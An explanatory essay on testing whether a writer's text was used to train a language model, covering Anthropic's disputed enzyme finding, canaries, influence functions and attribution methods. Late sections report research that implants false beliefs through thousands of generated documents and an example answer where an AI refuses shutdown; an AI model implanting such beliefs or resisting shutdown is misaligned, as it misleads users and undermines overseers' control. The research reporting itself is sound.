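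If the model recited a long passage from the blogger's essay, that would be strong evidence that her words were in the training data in some form. It would not show where the developer got them, since the model could have learned the essay from reposts. To connect the passage to her own site, she would need it to include a detail that only her copy had, such as a typo she corrected before anyone reposted the essay.

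### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme finding

Independent discovery became a practical question on 23 September 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made the finding with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, which biologists adapted for editing genes, is a bacterial defence system that stores short guide sequences between repeats in the bacterium's DNA.

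Anthropic named the new system ART. It occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes the search. About 950 Claude agents, each a copy of the model working on its own, spent 21 hours on a DNA database. They gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, selected 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. Nobody yet knows what ART does.

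Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, recognised the system. *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, says he told the *New York Times* that his team had studied the system for four years without publishing its results. He said the team had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three of those years, and he believed it had given the models important findings.

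Mestre gave the news agency more detail in a later interview, which Sabah published as *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026). Extensions gave Claude access to parts of his research environment, including project files on Google Drive and messages on Slack. His team called the system "jumbotrons", and he said that the overlap included the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar families of proteins. Mestre said he could not tell whether Claude had drawn on his work, although the headline refers to an alleged "stolen scientific discovery".

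Recul reports that he told CNN it was "essentially the same finding", but he did not accuse Anthropic of taking it deliberately. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. In the interview that Sabah published, he told the news agency that he would call the result AI-assisted science even if Claude had reached it without any help from his work. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that he decided to stop using Claude.

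According to Anadolu Ajansı, Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work that had described ART before, that Claude had not trained on users' input, and that the molecular biology team had no access to records of that input. The first claim doesn't conflict with Mestre's account, since his work was unpublished. The claim about training goes further than Anthropic's policy, which allows it to train on many consumer chats unless the user opts out. That claim and the policy are easiest to reconcile if Anthropic was referring to the model used in this search.

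In Anthropic's scientific paper *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence. They report that transcripts of the search show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats, and they link this behaviour to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. 张 (2026) adds in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* that the agent then compared the system with known families, counted the repeats and searched the literature before submitting it for human review.

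The DNA was in the agent's context, so an agent could notice the repeats without having learned anything from Mestre. That makes this very different from a recall test. The match between the two findings is also limited evidence of copying, because two teams that search the same viruses for unusual enzymes can find the same genes. Independent discovery would look far less likely if the two accounts shared an arbitrary detail, for example if Claude had called the system "jumbotrons" in its first report or had repeated a mistake from one of Mestre's drafts.

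| Explanation | How it fits the public evidence |
|---|---|
| Claude recited Mestre's finding from its weights | Poorly, because the transcripts show an agent working from the DNA |
| Training on his chats made the model more likely to pick out this system | Anthropic denies such training, but the transcripts can't rule out a small effect |
| Anthropic's biologists read his chats | Anthropic denies that they had access, and Mestre does not allege deliberate taking |
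| Published research and expert direction narrowed the search | Fairly well, though it is unclear by how much |
| Claude found the system independently in the DNA | Well, but a small effect of training would look much the same |

Some evidence suggests that experts contributed to the result. Earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase itself, though not, according to Anthropic, the repeats or the partner protein. Mestre said in the agency interview carried by Sabah that the prompt set a fairly narrow biological problem and that specialists had computed the dataset beforehand. According to Recul, Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. All of this could be true even if Mestre's chats were not in the training data.

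The transcripts record what the agent did but not why it picked one strange stretch of DNA over another. Anthropic could investigate this by searching Mythos 5's training data for Mestre's drafts and letting an outside expert check the search. Another test would be to give the same prompt and database to a capable model from a developer whose products his team had never used. If that model also picked out ART, that would show that a model can find the system without his unpublished work, although Claude might still have drawn on that work. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the other model might just be worse at biology.

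## Can a writer plant text in advance that makes the test sound?

The blogger can add text to her next essay that she has picked at random from a set of alternatives. A model that has never seen her pick can't do better than chance at telling it from the others, so she doesn't have to guess how a model trained without the essay would behave. Researchers call such planted text a canary.

### The rank test

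Suppose a writer has a computer generate 1,000 random strings, such as "vq7Lx0-kd93T". She picks one at random, puts it at the end of her essay and keeps the other 999 private. When a developer releases a new model, she measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and sorts them from lowest to highest. If the developer trained on the essay, the planted string should be near the top of the list.

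Zhang and colleagues show that this procedure puts a strict limit on false positives. If there are N strings, and she counts a place in the top k as a positive result, then

false positive rate ≤ k / N

The proof ranks the N strings by their loss under any model that her choice of string can't have affected. At most k strings can be in the top k places, provided that ties count against her. She was equally likely to draw any of the N strings, so the chance that she drew one of the strings in those places is at most k/N. This holds for every model the developer might have trained without the string, so it also holds for the one the developer did train.

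If the planted string ranks first out of 1,000, the false positive rate is at most 0.1%. If the writer had decided beforehand to accept any rank in the top ten, it would be at most 1%.

The probability comes from her own draw, so she doesn't need the developer's data or a retrained model. One of the strings might have a very low loss for an unrelated reason, such as resembling a common product code, but this would mislead her only if she had drawn that string. The limit applies to each test separately, so if she tries the string on 20 models, the chance of at least one false positive can be as high as 2%.

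### A version that needs only answers

She can't measure a loss on her own text with most commercial models, but she can use the same idea with ordinary questions. Suppose she is about to publish five essays, each with a small detail she can choose freely, such as the name of a boat in a painting. She writes down ten options for each detail and picks one with a ten-sided die. Later she asks the model a multiple-choice question about each essay, with the ten options in random order.

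If the model never saw the essays, each answer has a one in ten chance of matching her die roll. The chance that all five match is (1/10)⁵, or one in 100,000. These odds hold even if the model strongly favors one answer, such as the boat name *Kittiwake*, because the die gave all ten options an equal chance. She has to roll separately for each essay, because if one roll settled all five details, a single lucky match could make every answer correct.

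She also has to set the pass mark before she asks.

| Correct answers required | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.001% |
| At least four | 0.046% |
| At least three | 0.86% |
| At least two | 8.1% |

If she asks each question many times, she should count only the most common answer.

### When the guarantee holds

The boat's name has to be drawn at random. If the blogger chooses the name that sounds best, a model might produce the same name without having trained on the blog.

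The test is sound only if nobody else quotes the canary. The name Harry Potter would fail this condition even if Rowling had chosen it at random, because so many other pages repeat it. Other people are unlikely to repeat a random string at the foot of a page. But a reviewer could easily mention a detail like the boat, so the writer should pick details that nobody would bother to repeat.

She also has to keep the candidates secret. If she posts the list and says which string she planted, a model can learn the answer from that post. Posting the list alone can also spoil the test, because a model trained on it may learn all 1,000 strings, and the planted one will no longer stand out.

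A judge would also want to know that the writer didn't make up the list after seeing which strings the model scored well. In *SIGIL*, Weinberg (2026) proposes placing the details in sealed escrow when the writer publishes.

A writer who wants to learn which version of her text a developer used could put one string on her blog, another in her newsletter and a third in drafts she pastes into a chatbot.

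### Random strings and copyright traps

In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) tested random strings by training small models on text from the Pile. They added the same string to many documents and compared the model's loss on it with its losses on other random strings. Marking more than about 200 documents brought little further benefit. Longer strings were easier to detect because their losses vary less by chance. With an 80-character string in 256 documents, detection weakened as the training text grew to 12 billion tokens, but hardly weakened in a model with 410 million parameters.

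They also found a natural experiment in BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Its training data contain many hashes, random-looking codes that software computes from files. The researchers could reliably detect hashes that occurred more than about 90 times in the 341 billion tokens. Some 128-character hashes were detectable after far fewer occurrences, one after only 12, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100. Two of the long hashes were hard to detect despite occurring many times, because all the occurrences were in the same document. The blogger would therefore do better to put one string in 90 posts than to repeat it 90 times in one post.

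A copyright trap was originally a detail such as a fictitious street on a map, which exposed anyone who copied the map. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) instead used passages generated by a language model, which they inserted into thousands of public-domain books. A partner team trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch on 3 trillion tokens, including the books. The table gives the AUC of a test that divides the model's loss on the trap by a second model's loss on it.

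| Copies in the book | 25-token trap | 50-token trap | 100-token trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.515 | 0.506 | 0.552 |
| 100 | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.639 |
| 1,000 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.748 |

Without traps, existing tests could barely tell which books the model had trained on, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52. The tests did much better on the longest and most repeated traps, but these were 100-token passages repeated 1,000 times, which makes 100,000 tokens, about 37 times the length of the clock essay. Even then, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the test would catch only about 24% of the traps at a false positive rate of 5%, and less than 2% at a rate of 0.1%. Odd wording made these traps easier to detect, with the AUC rising from about 0.65 for the most predictable to about 0.8 for the least predictable.

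BLOOM probably needed fewer copies because it has over 100 times as many parameters and trained on about a ninth as much text. Zhang and colleagues point out that Meeus and colleagues did not put a limit on their test's false positive rate. A writer could set a limit by generating many similar passages and choosing the trap from them at random.

### Watermarked rewordings

Few essayists would want a thousand copies of a strange passage in their work. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) describes a way to spread the mark through the whole text instead. A language model rewords each document several times, with a different secret key for each version. Each time the model chooses a word, the key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the program makes the green ones slightly more probable. The writer publishes one version and keeps the others private. Later,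 the tester checks whether the suspect model has a lower perplexity on the published version than on the private ones.

Rastogi and colleagues continued training a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 3.3 billion tokens, including 44 posts from the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*. The model saw each post once. The posts averaged about 2,200 tokens, a little less than the clock essay. Comparing the posts paragraph by paragraph gave a p-value of 0.0024, so a collection of ordinary posts can be enough to detect training in a training set of this size.

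However, the writer has to publish a language model's version of her prose. When the researchers showed authors reworded versions of 40 abstracts from their own papers, the authors wanted changes to 12. A blogger who cares about her sentences would probably want changes to a larger share.

Rastogi and colleagues found no false positives in their own checks of STAMP. But *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) reports that its false positive rate could exceed the intended level on models that had not trained on the marked text. STAMP uses a t-test, which relies on assumptions about how the perplexities vary. A rank test would not need those assumptions. The writer could choose at random which of six versions of each paragraph to publish, then count how often the model's perplexity was lowest on the published version. If the model had not trained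 on the published text, this should happen at most one time in six on average.

*Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SPECTRA. A language model writes ten paraphrases of a passage, and a second model scores each for predictability using Min-K%++. The writer publishes a paraphrase that scores about the same as the original, so that its wording is not unusually predictable from the start. The tester later scores both versions with the suspect model, and checks whether the ratio of the published version's score to the original's has shifted from the ratio in the second model.

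Shetty and colleagues continued the training of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters on 5 billion tokens, adding 216 to 500 short passages from each of four sources. The resulting p-values ranged from 2 × 10⁻¹² to 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰, and 100 to 150 passages were enough to pass their threshold of 0.0001. Before it trained on the passages, the same model had already given p-values between 0.003 and 0.02 for three of the sources, which would have been false accusations at the usual 5% threshold. The stricter threshold avoids these errors, but four sources are too few to show that the test is wrong only once in 10,000 times. Ranking the published paraphrase against equally likely alternatives would have guaranteed a limit on the rate of false accusations, but SPECTRA does not do this.

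Huang and colleagues' own method has such a guarantee and needs only the model's answers. The writer draws 250 random pairs of common words, and a language model edits her texts so that the words in each pair appear together more often. The tester then has the suspect model write 20,000 short texts and checks whether the secret pairs appear together more often than other pairs. The researchers fine-tuned four models on exam questions marked this way and detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs at a 5% threshold. When the marked questions made up only 0.7% of the fine-tuning text, the typical result was still significant for the two larger models but not for the two smaller ones. They did not test the method in pretraining.

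### Invented facts

A model can also reveal a canary by answering a question about something that doesn't exist. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) made up a dish named Heritage Pie and picked its country (Argentina) and ingredients (pheasant, okra and papaya) at random from lists. They then had a language model write many different documents about it. When they trained small models from scratch on 100 million tokens, they needed about 256 of these documents to detect the pie reliably from the model's loss.

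They also continued training OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on another 100 million tokens and 1,000 documents about the pie. After further training on trivia questions, the model answered questions about the pie's country and ingredients correctly 76.5% of the time. If each list had 50 options, the chance of guessing all four details would be one in 6.25 million. This is the most encouraging experiment described here for someone who can only ask questions, but the pie documents made up about 0.5% of the text in that stage. To reach the same share of 10 trillion tokens, a writer would have to publish 50 billion tokens about the pie.

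Weinberg's SIGIL uses five kinds of canary: invented phrases, invented claims, rare words, unusual word order and marks in computer code. The paper reports detection rates of 33% to 78% at a false positive rate of 5%, with an overall AUC of 0.892, but Weinberg simulated these results and did not train any models. The simulator drew scores from bell curves, and a formula raised the average for "trained" models according to their size, the type of canary and the share of marked documents. The finding that larger models are easier to test was therefore built into the simulation. SIGIL also uses a t-test on word probabilities, so it doesn't have the rank test's guarantee.

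### What can stop a canary from working

The rank test limits false positives but doesn't make a canary easier to detect. Most of the experiments used far more planted text, relative to the training data, than a blogger could supply.

| Design | How researchers tested it | Planted text as a share of the training text | Answers alone are enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | Training small models from scratch | About 0.0002% in the largest run | No |
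| Copyright traps | Training a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch | At most 0.000007% for one trap | No |
| STAMP on blog posts | Continued pretraining | 0.003% | No |
| SPECTRA | Continued pretraining | 0.001% to 0.003% per source | No |
| Word pairs | Fine-tuning | 0.7% or more | Yes |
| Invented facts | Continued pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model | About 0.5% | Yes |
| SIGIL | Simulation only | No real training text | No |

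The 44 newsletter posts would make up less than 0.000001% of GPT-6 Astra's training text, a share about 3,000 times smaller than in the STAMP experiment. Larger models need less repetition, but nobody has shown that this makes up for so large a difference.

Deduplication can remove the repeated text that many canaries depend on. Cui and colleagues tried a filter that deletes long passages found in more than one document. It removed about half of the identical 100-token passages they had planted but missed random strings of 10 characters. Short strings may therefore be more likely to survive, but Wei and colleagues got their best results with long ones. To avoid deduplication, Shilov and colleagues propose planting slightly different versions of a trap instead of exact copies. Cui and colleagues' documents about the pie passed the filter because each was worded differently.

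A developer could also look for canaries on purpose. Cui and colleagues built a simple filter that flags phrases with an unusual combination of frequency and predictability. It could detect random strings and repeated passages, but not the pie. Ordinary cleaning can remove some marks. Wei and colleagues also tested replacing letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, and a program that strips non-English characters would delete those.

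A string hidden in a part of the page's code that browsers don't display may also be discarded before training, because developers usually extract the main text from a page first. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that Apache Nutch, the crawler software used for Common Crawl, fetched a trap hidden this way, but they did not test whether the trap survived extraction. A visible line in the body of the essay is safer, though it makes the essay less attractive.

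### Writing that is already online

A canary can't show whether a developer trained on "The Clock on the Landing" as the blogger first posted it. She didn't choose any of its wording at random, so there are no equally likely alternatives to rank it against. Rastogi and colleagues believe that all existing statistical methods share this limitation.

She could still add a random string to the page today. No model already trained can contain it, but she could use it to test whether a later model was trained on the marked version. If a developer trains a model on a copy of the page saved before she added the string, the test won't detect that the essay was used.

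## Can a document change a model's answers without being recalled?

Suppose the blogger asks a model, "My old clock runs slow. Should I have it repaired?" and it advises her to leave the fault alone because a clock's faults are part of its history. "The Clock on the Landing" makes the same argument, but the model fails every question about the essay. Training on the essay may still have made this advice more likely, because a model can store text that it can't recall, and a text can also shift the weights slightly without leaving any content to recall.

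### Influence as a difference between two models

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, start from the usual definition:

influence of z = m(model trained on D) − m(model trained on D without z)

Here z is the text, D is the training data and m is whatever the tester measures. For the blogger, m could be the probability that the model advises leaving the fault alone. If that probability is 31% for a model trained with her essay and 30% for one trained without it, the essay's influence on that answer is one percentage point. Its influence on the model's answer to a question about income tax might be zero.

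The formula assumes that the same data always produce the same model. But training usually starts from random weights and processes the texts in random order, so two runs on the same data give different models. In the 2023 study *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, pairs of image classifiers that differed only in a slight change to one starting weight disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5% of their predictions after a short training run, compared with about 8.5% for pairs with entirely different random choices.

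Comparing one model trained with the essay to one trained without it therefore can't show the essay's influence, because the difference between 31% and 30% could be chance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead define influence as a change in the distribution of results over many runs. An average can miss part of that change. *f-INE* (2025) gives the example of two harmful texts. Removing one raises a model's accuracy by 0.1% every time, while removing the other raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The average effect is the same, but someone who retrains only once will probably see no benefit from removing the second text.

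Averaging over runs also takes a lot of compute. Suppose the probability of the clock advice varies between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the essay raises it by a tenth of a point. Detecting that increase with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate would take about 1,600 models trained with the essay and 1,600 without it.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured this noise in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* by training models several times on each of many random subsets of a dataset. The variance from chance was 0.39 times the variance from changing the subset for GPT-2, a small language model, and 3.43 times for an image classifier. Each change of subset replaced many training examples at once, so the noise would be far larger relative to the effect of a single essay.

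*MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains that a developer can remove the noise by giving both runs the same starting weights and order of texts. The comparison then applies to that particular run. An outsider can't do this because they have neither the starting weights nor the order.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Most researchers estimate influence from a single trained model. The best-known method is the influence function, which Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied to models with up to 52 billion parameters. It asks what would happen if the essay counted slightly more in training. Training tries to minimise the average loss over N texts, and the method adds a little extra loss from the essay:

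average loss on all N texts + ε × loss on the essay

Setting ε to 1/N is like adding a copy of the essay, and setting it to −1/N is like removing one. The estimate takes four steps.

1. Compute the essay's gradient, a list of numbers that gives the effect of each of the model's weights on the essay's loss. Moving the weights in the opposite direction makes the essay more probable.
2. Correct for curvature. Some moves would quickly worsen the model's predictions of its other training texts, so the weights would shift only a little in those directions. A table called the Hessian, H, describes this curvature.
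3. Compute how the log probability of the answer depends on each weight.
4. Multiply each weight's estimated shift by the answer's sensitivity to that weight, and add up the products.

In symbols, where ∇ stands for a gradient:

change in log p(answer) ≈ −ε × ∇log p(answer) · H⁻¹ · ∇loss(essay)

Here is the calculation for an imaginary model with two weights.

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
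| Push from the essay | 4 | 1 |
| Curvature | 8 | 0.5 |
| Shift (push divided by curvature) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Sensitivity of the answer | 2 | 3 |
| Shift × sensitivity | 1 | 6 |

The products add up to 7. With 1,000 training texts, one more copy of the essay would raise the answer's log probability by 0.007, which would increase a probability of 30% to 30.2%. Without the correction for curvature, the total would be 11, and most of it would come from weight A.

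A real model has billions of weights, so nobody can compute the full Hessian. Grosse and colleagues approximated it one layer at a time. Simpler methods leave out the Hessian and only check whether the gradients of the essay and the answer point the same way. Chang and colleagues compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers so they could compare answers from an 8-billion-parameter model with all 365 million passages in its training data.

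The derivation assumes that training ends at a single best set of weights, which is rarely true of large models. According to Grosse and colleagues, influence functions instead approximate the effect of nudging the finished model towards a text while keeping its other predictions nearly the same. The method could therefore miss an essay's effect on how the model learned from later texts. Mlodozeniec and colleagues partly defend it by proving that, under certain assumptions, it approximates the effect of a text over a long training run.

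The formula also gives a number for any text, including text the developer never used. A large estimate for the clock essay would mean that adding a copy to the training data should change the answer, but it would not be evidence that the model was trained on the essay.

A newer method, *MAGIC* (2025), avoids the assumption about a best set of weights by calculating how a small change in each text's emphasis carries through every step of training. It predicts the effect of changing the data almost exactly, by the standard measures. But *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that the underlying calculation takes close to as much compute as training itself, and *MathaMAGICal* found that the method's validity depends on the training recipe.

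### Many texts with small effects

Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to find out whether a model's answers depend on a few passages or on many. They estimated the influence of millions of passages, each 512 tokens long. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. An influence of 0.1 would raise that probability from 30% to about 33%. Values above 0.1 were rare, and no passage exceeded 1 for the eight answers they plotted. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from many passages together.

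But the effect was uneven. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12 to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. The researchers searched only a fraction of the training data, so they may have missed stronger passages. They also studied models before post-training, which can change the answers again.

Influential passages were very different in small and large models. In one example, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but were about subjects such as bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer is sorry to see its crew leave, and a story about a man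 close to death in the desert.

The clock essay could similarly affect a large model's advice about an old chair. If the blogger searches only for her own phrases, or checks only answers about clocks, she could miss most of the essay's influence.

### Checks against real retraining

Recent studies have compared such estimates with the results of retraining models. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) did this for single passages in *LoRIF*. They trained GPT-2 on 1,024 passages with 50 different sets of random choices. For each set, they trained another 50 models that each lacked one passage, for a total of 2,550 runs. Their method's ranking of the 50 passages had an average correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This correlation is modest even though each passage was about a thousandth of the training data, whereas the clock essay would be less than a billionth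 of GPT-6 Astra's.

Groups of passages have clearer effects. In a larger set of 232,585 passages, removing the 128 that the method ranked highest for a test passage raised the model's perplexity on that passage by 0.87 on average, while removing the 128 ranked lowest reduced it by 0.07. The same researchers applied their method to a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, but did not check those estimates by full retraining.

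Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained models with and without all the sentences they could find that supported a particular fact or grammatical pattern. They then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained it. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. Many of the others mentioned only one part.

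A model trained on Wikipedia got 20.5% of the tested facts right, and removing the sentences lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points. Some of the model's answers apparently came from related facts and general patterns. The researchers trained only one model for each condition, so part of the difference could be chance.

An answer is harder to trace to a particular document when many documents say the same thing. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) taught a model invented facts and tested whether attribution methods could find the documents that stated them. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share that one popular method found fell from about 90% to below 10%. The share found by another fell from 70% to 45%. The researchers traced much of the problem to averaging over whole documents, when only a few words in each had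 taught the fact. Focusing on those words and changing how the method computes gradients raised the share by 35 to 72 percentage points. If many people have made the clock essay's argument, the essay's contribution will be especially hard to isolate.

### Matching words

A search for shared wording is much simpler. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds the stretches of an open OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. It searches trillions of tokens, including post-training data, usually in less than five seconds. If it matched "he put it right every Sunday before lunch" to a copy of the clock essay, the blogger would know that the essay was in the training data. She could not use it on a commercial model whose training data is private.

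A match does not show that the document caused the answer. The model might have learned the phrase from another copy, or composed it from common words. The tool would also miss a document that changed the model's advice if none of its phrases appeared in the answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study a model's moral judgements and found little word-for-word overlap with its training data. Of the matching words, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its decisions. The decisions were probably much shorter than the reasoning, so their share of the matches would have been small anyway.

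A passage can also share an answer's subject without affecting the answer much. In their work on influence estimates, Li and colleagues compared a method that retrieves similar passages with an older gradient-based method. An AI judge rated the similar passages more relevant (2.83 out of 5, against 2.49). But when the researchers trained the model for one more step on the passages each method chose, the similar passages raised the answer's probability only about a quarter as much as the gradient-based method's passages did.

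### Documents that change beliefs and conduct

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows more directly that documents can change a model's answers to questions that don't mention them. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B further on 40,000 generated documents for each of 24 false claims, including that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Afterwards the model used 450°F when it wrote software for an oven, and the false temperature also affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs.

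The false beliefs typically emerged after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens, though claims that contradicted basic knowledge needed more. Training on paraphrases of a single text worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but the belief spread less to indirect ones. It made little difference whether the documents cited famous people, invented people or nobody. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used the same technique with 10,000 documents for each of 25 models.

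Documents can also change how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), models with 6.9 billion parameters chose between a safe and an unsafe action in invented situations, such as one where they could deceive their developers. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the unsafe action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text consisted of stories and articles about AI systems behaving well, the rate fell to 9%. The same amount of text about AI systems behaving badly raised it to 51%.

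The text about good behaviour still reduced unsafe choices from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, but the text about bad behaviour had no effect on those questions. The benefit of the good examples also persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the unsafe action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

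Two studies used writing closer to a personal essay. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that such training moved six models 14 to 23 points towards those beliefs on kinds of question not in the training set. Removing the test situations most similar to the training examples hardly changed the result. In *Assert, don't describe* (2026), texts that made moral judgements about the treatment of animals shifted a model's reasoning more than concrete descriptions of the same scenes. An essay that argues for leaving old clocks alone might therefore influence a model more than one that only describes a clock.

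One text can visibly affect a model's answers if it gets enough weight in training. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) inserted single odd texts into a model's further training. After learning a text that featured the colour vermilion, the model began to describe unrelated things as vermilion. When the researchers inserted two texts at once, each filled one place in a mini-batch, a far larger share than an essay would have in pretraining.

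### What follows for one author

| Text | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The clock essay | 1 | 2,700 |
| A blog with 500 posts of that length | 500 | 1.35 million |
| One false claim, when the belief began to emerge | 2,000 to 10,000 | 1 to 5 million |
| Good conduct by AI systems | About 7.5 million | 5.5 billion |

The blog is about as long as the smallest set of documents that changed a model's belief. But those documents all supported one claim, and the model was trained on them in a short final stage. The blogger's posts cover many subjects, and in GPT-6 Astra's data they would be mixed with more than 10 trillion tokens of other text. She would need about 37 million essays to make up 1% of that.

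These experiments do not rule out an effect from smaller amounts. The researchers wanted changes large enough to measure, and many of the claims they tested contradicted what the model had already learned. If hardly anyone else has written about the faults of longcase clocks, one essay could change a model's answers about them more than we would expect from these numbers. The effect of an essay on a popular subject would probably be too small to detect among thousands of similar texts.

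### What an outsider can test

With an open model whose training data are public, the blogger could search the data for her essay and, if she found it, estimate its influence on the repair advice. She could also train the model a little further on the essay and ask the question again. That would show how the essay can change the model's answer, but not how it affected the model in the original training.

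A user doesn't have a commercial model's weights or training data, so she can't currently measure how much one document influenced one answer. A resemblance between the model's advice or style and her own is a reason to investigate, but the model could have learned either from other writers.

She can still ask the repair question of a model released before she first made the argument anywhere, as she would in a recall test. If that model recommends leaving the fault alone just as often, the newer one could also have reached the advice without her writing. If only the newer model recommends it, her essay may be the cause, but so may any other difference between the two models.

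## How much does a failed test lower the chance that the text was used?

In the blogger's imaginary trial, the test failed on 70 of the 100 essays that the developer had used and on 95 of the 100 that it had not. If she picks one of the 200 at random and the test fails, the chance that the developer used that essay falls from 50% to 42% (70 out of 165).

Bayes' rule applies in the same way to any test. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and 80% corresponds to odds of 4.

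odds after a failed test = odds before × (1 − power) / (1 − false positive rate)

A failed test multiplies the odds that the developer used the text by the chance of failure if the developer used it, divided by the chance of failure if the developer did not. For the 200 essays, the odds fall from 1 to 0.70 / 0.95, or 0.74, which is again a probability of 42%.

### Three cases

Suppose the blogger starts from even odds and the false positive rate is 1%.

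| Power | Odds after a failed test | Probability that the text was used | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.96 | 49% | A post that appears once in the training data |
| 60% | 0.40 | 29% | An essay copied about a dozen times |
| 95% | 0.05 | 5% | A text copied hundreds of times |

The examples are only illustrative, because nobody has measured these powers for a commercial model. The closest measurements are in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026). The researchers re-ran the official mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and replaced a little of its data with one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. The official model's training data was the same apart from these replacements, so it provided the baseline for how well a model could predict each document without training on it.

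Even with this ideal comparison, the main test caught only 3.8% of the documents inserted once, at a false positive rate of 1%. A refined version caught 8.8%. Without a comparison model, no test caught more than 1.6%. If a test with that detection rate finds nothing, a 50% chance that the text was used falls by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

Power rose quickly when the researchers inserted scientific papers several times. The last column applies Bayes' rule to their results, starting from 50%.

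| Copies | Power | Probability after a failed test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 48.7% |
| 2 | 14% | 46.5% |
| 4 | 41% | 37.3% |
| 8 | 79% | 17.5% |

These figures are rough because each of the higher counts had only about 100 pairs. They are also higher than a tester without a comparison model should expect. If the scores in the Hubble experiment by Wei and colleagues follow bell curves of equal width, the best test would have detected about 14% of book passages with 16 copies and about 92% of those with 64, at the same false positive rate of 1%. The 60% in the middle case is therefore plausible for a dozen copies under good conditions, but a recall test on a commercial model could do much worse.

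### A test that failed on books Meta had used

Thirteen authors sued Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided in June 2025. Meta did not dispute that it had trained its Llama models on their books. Yet neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the books, according to Mondaq's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Meta had post-trained the models to prevent such output. A test that required Llama to reproduce 100 words would have failed for all thirteen authors.

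A different test had much more power on at least one of these books. Cooper and colleagues used the word probabilities of Llama 3.1 70B before post-training and found that the model had memorised most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, one of the thirteen. Power therefore has to be estimated separately for each test and kind of text.

### Where the blogger starts

The probability after a failed test also depends on the probability before it. Jebreel and Sánchez recommend trying several plausible values when the prior probability is unknown. With a false positive rate of 1%, they give these results.

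| Probability before | After failure at 5% power | At 60% power | At 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 49% | 29% | 5% |
| 90% | 90% | 78% | 31% |

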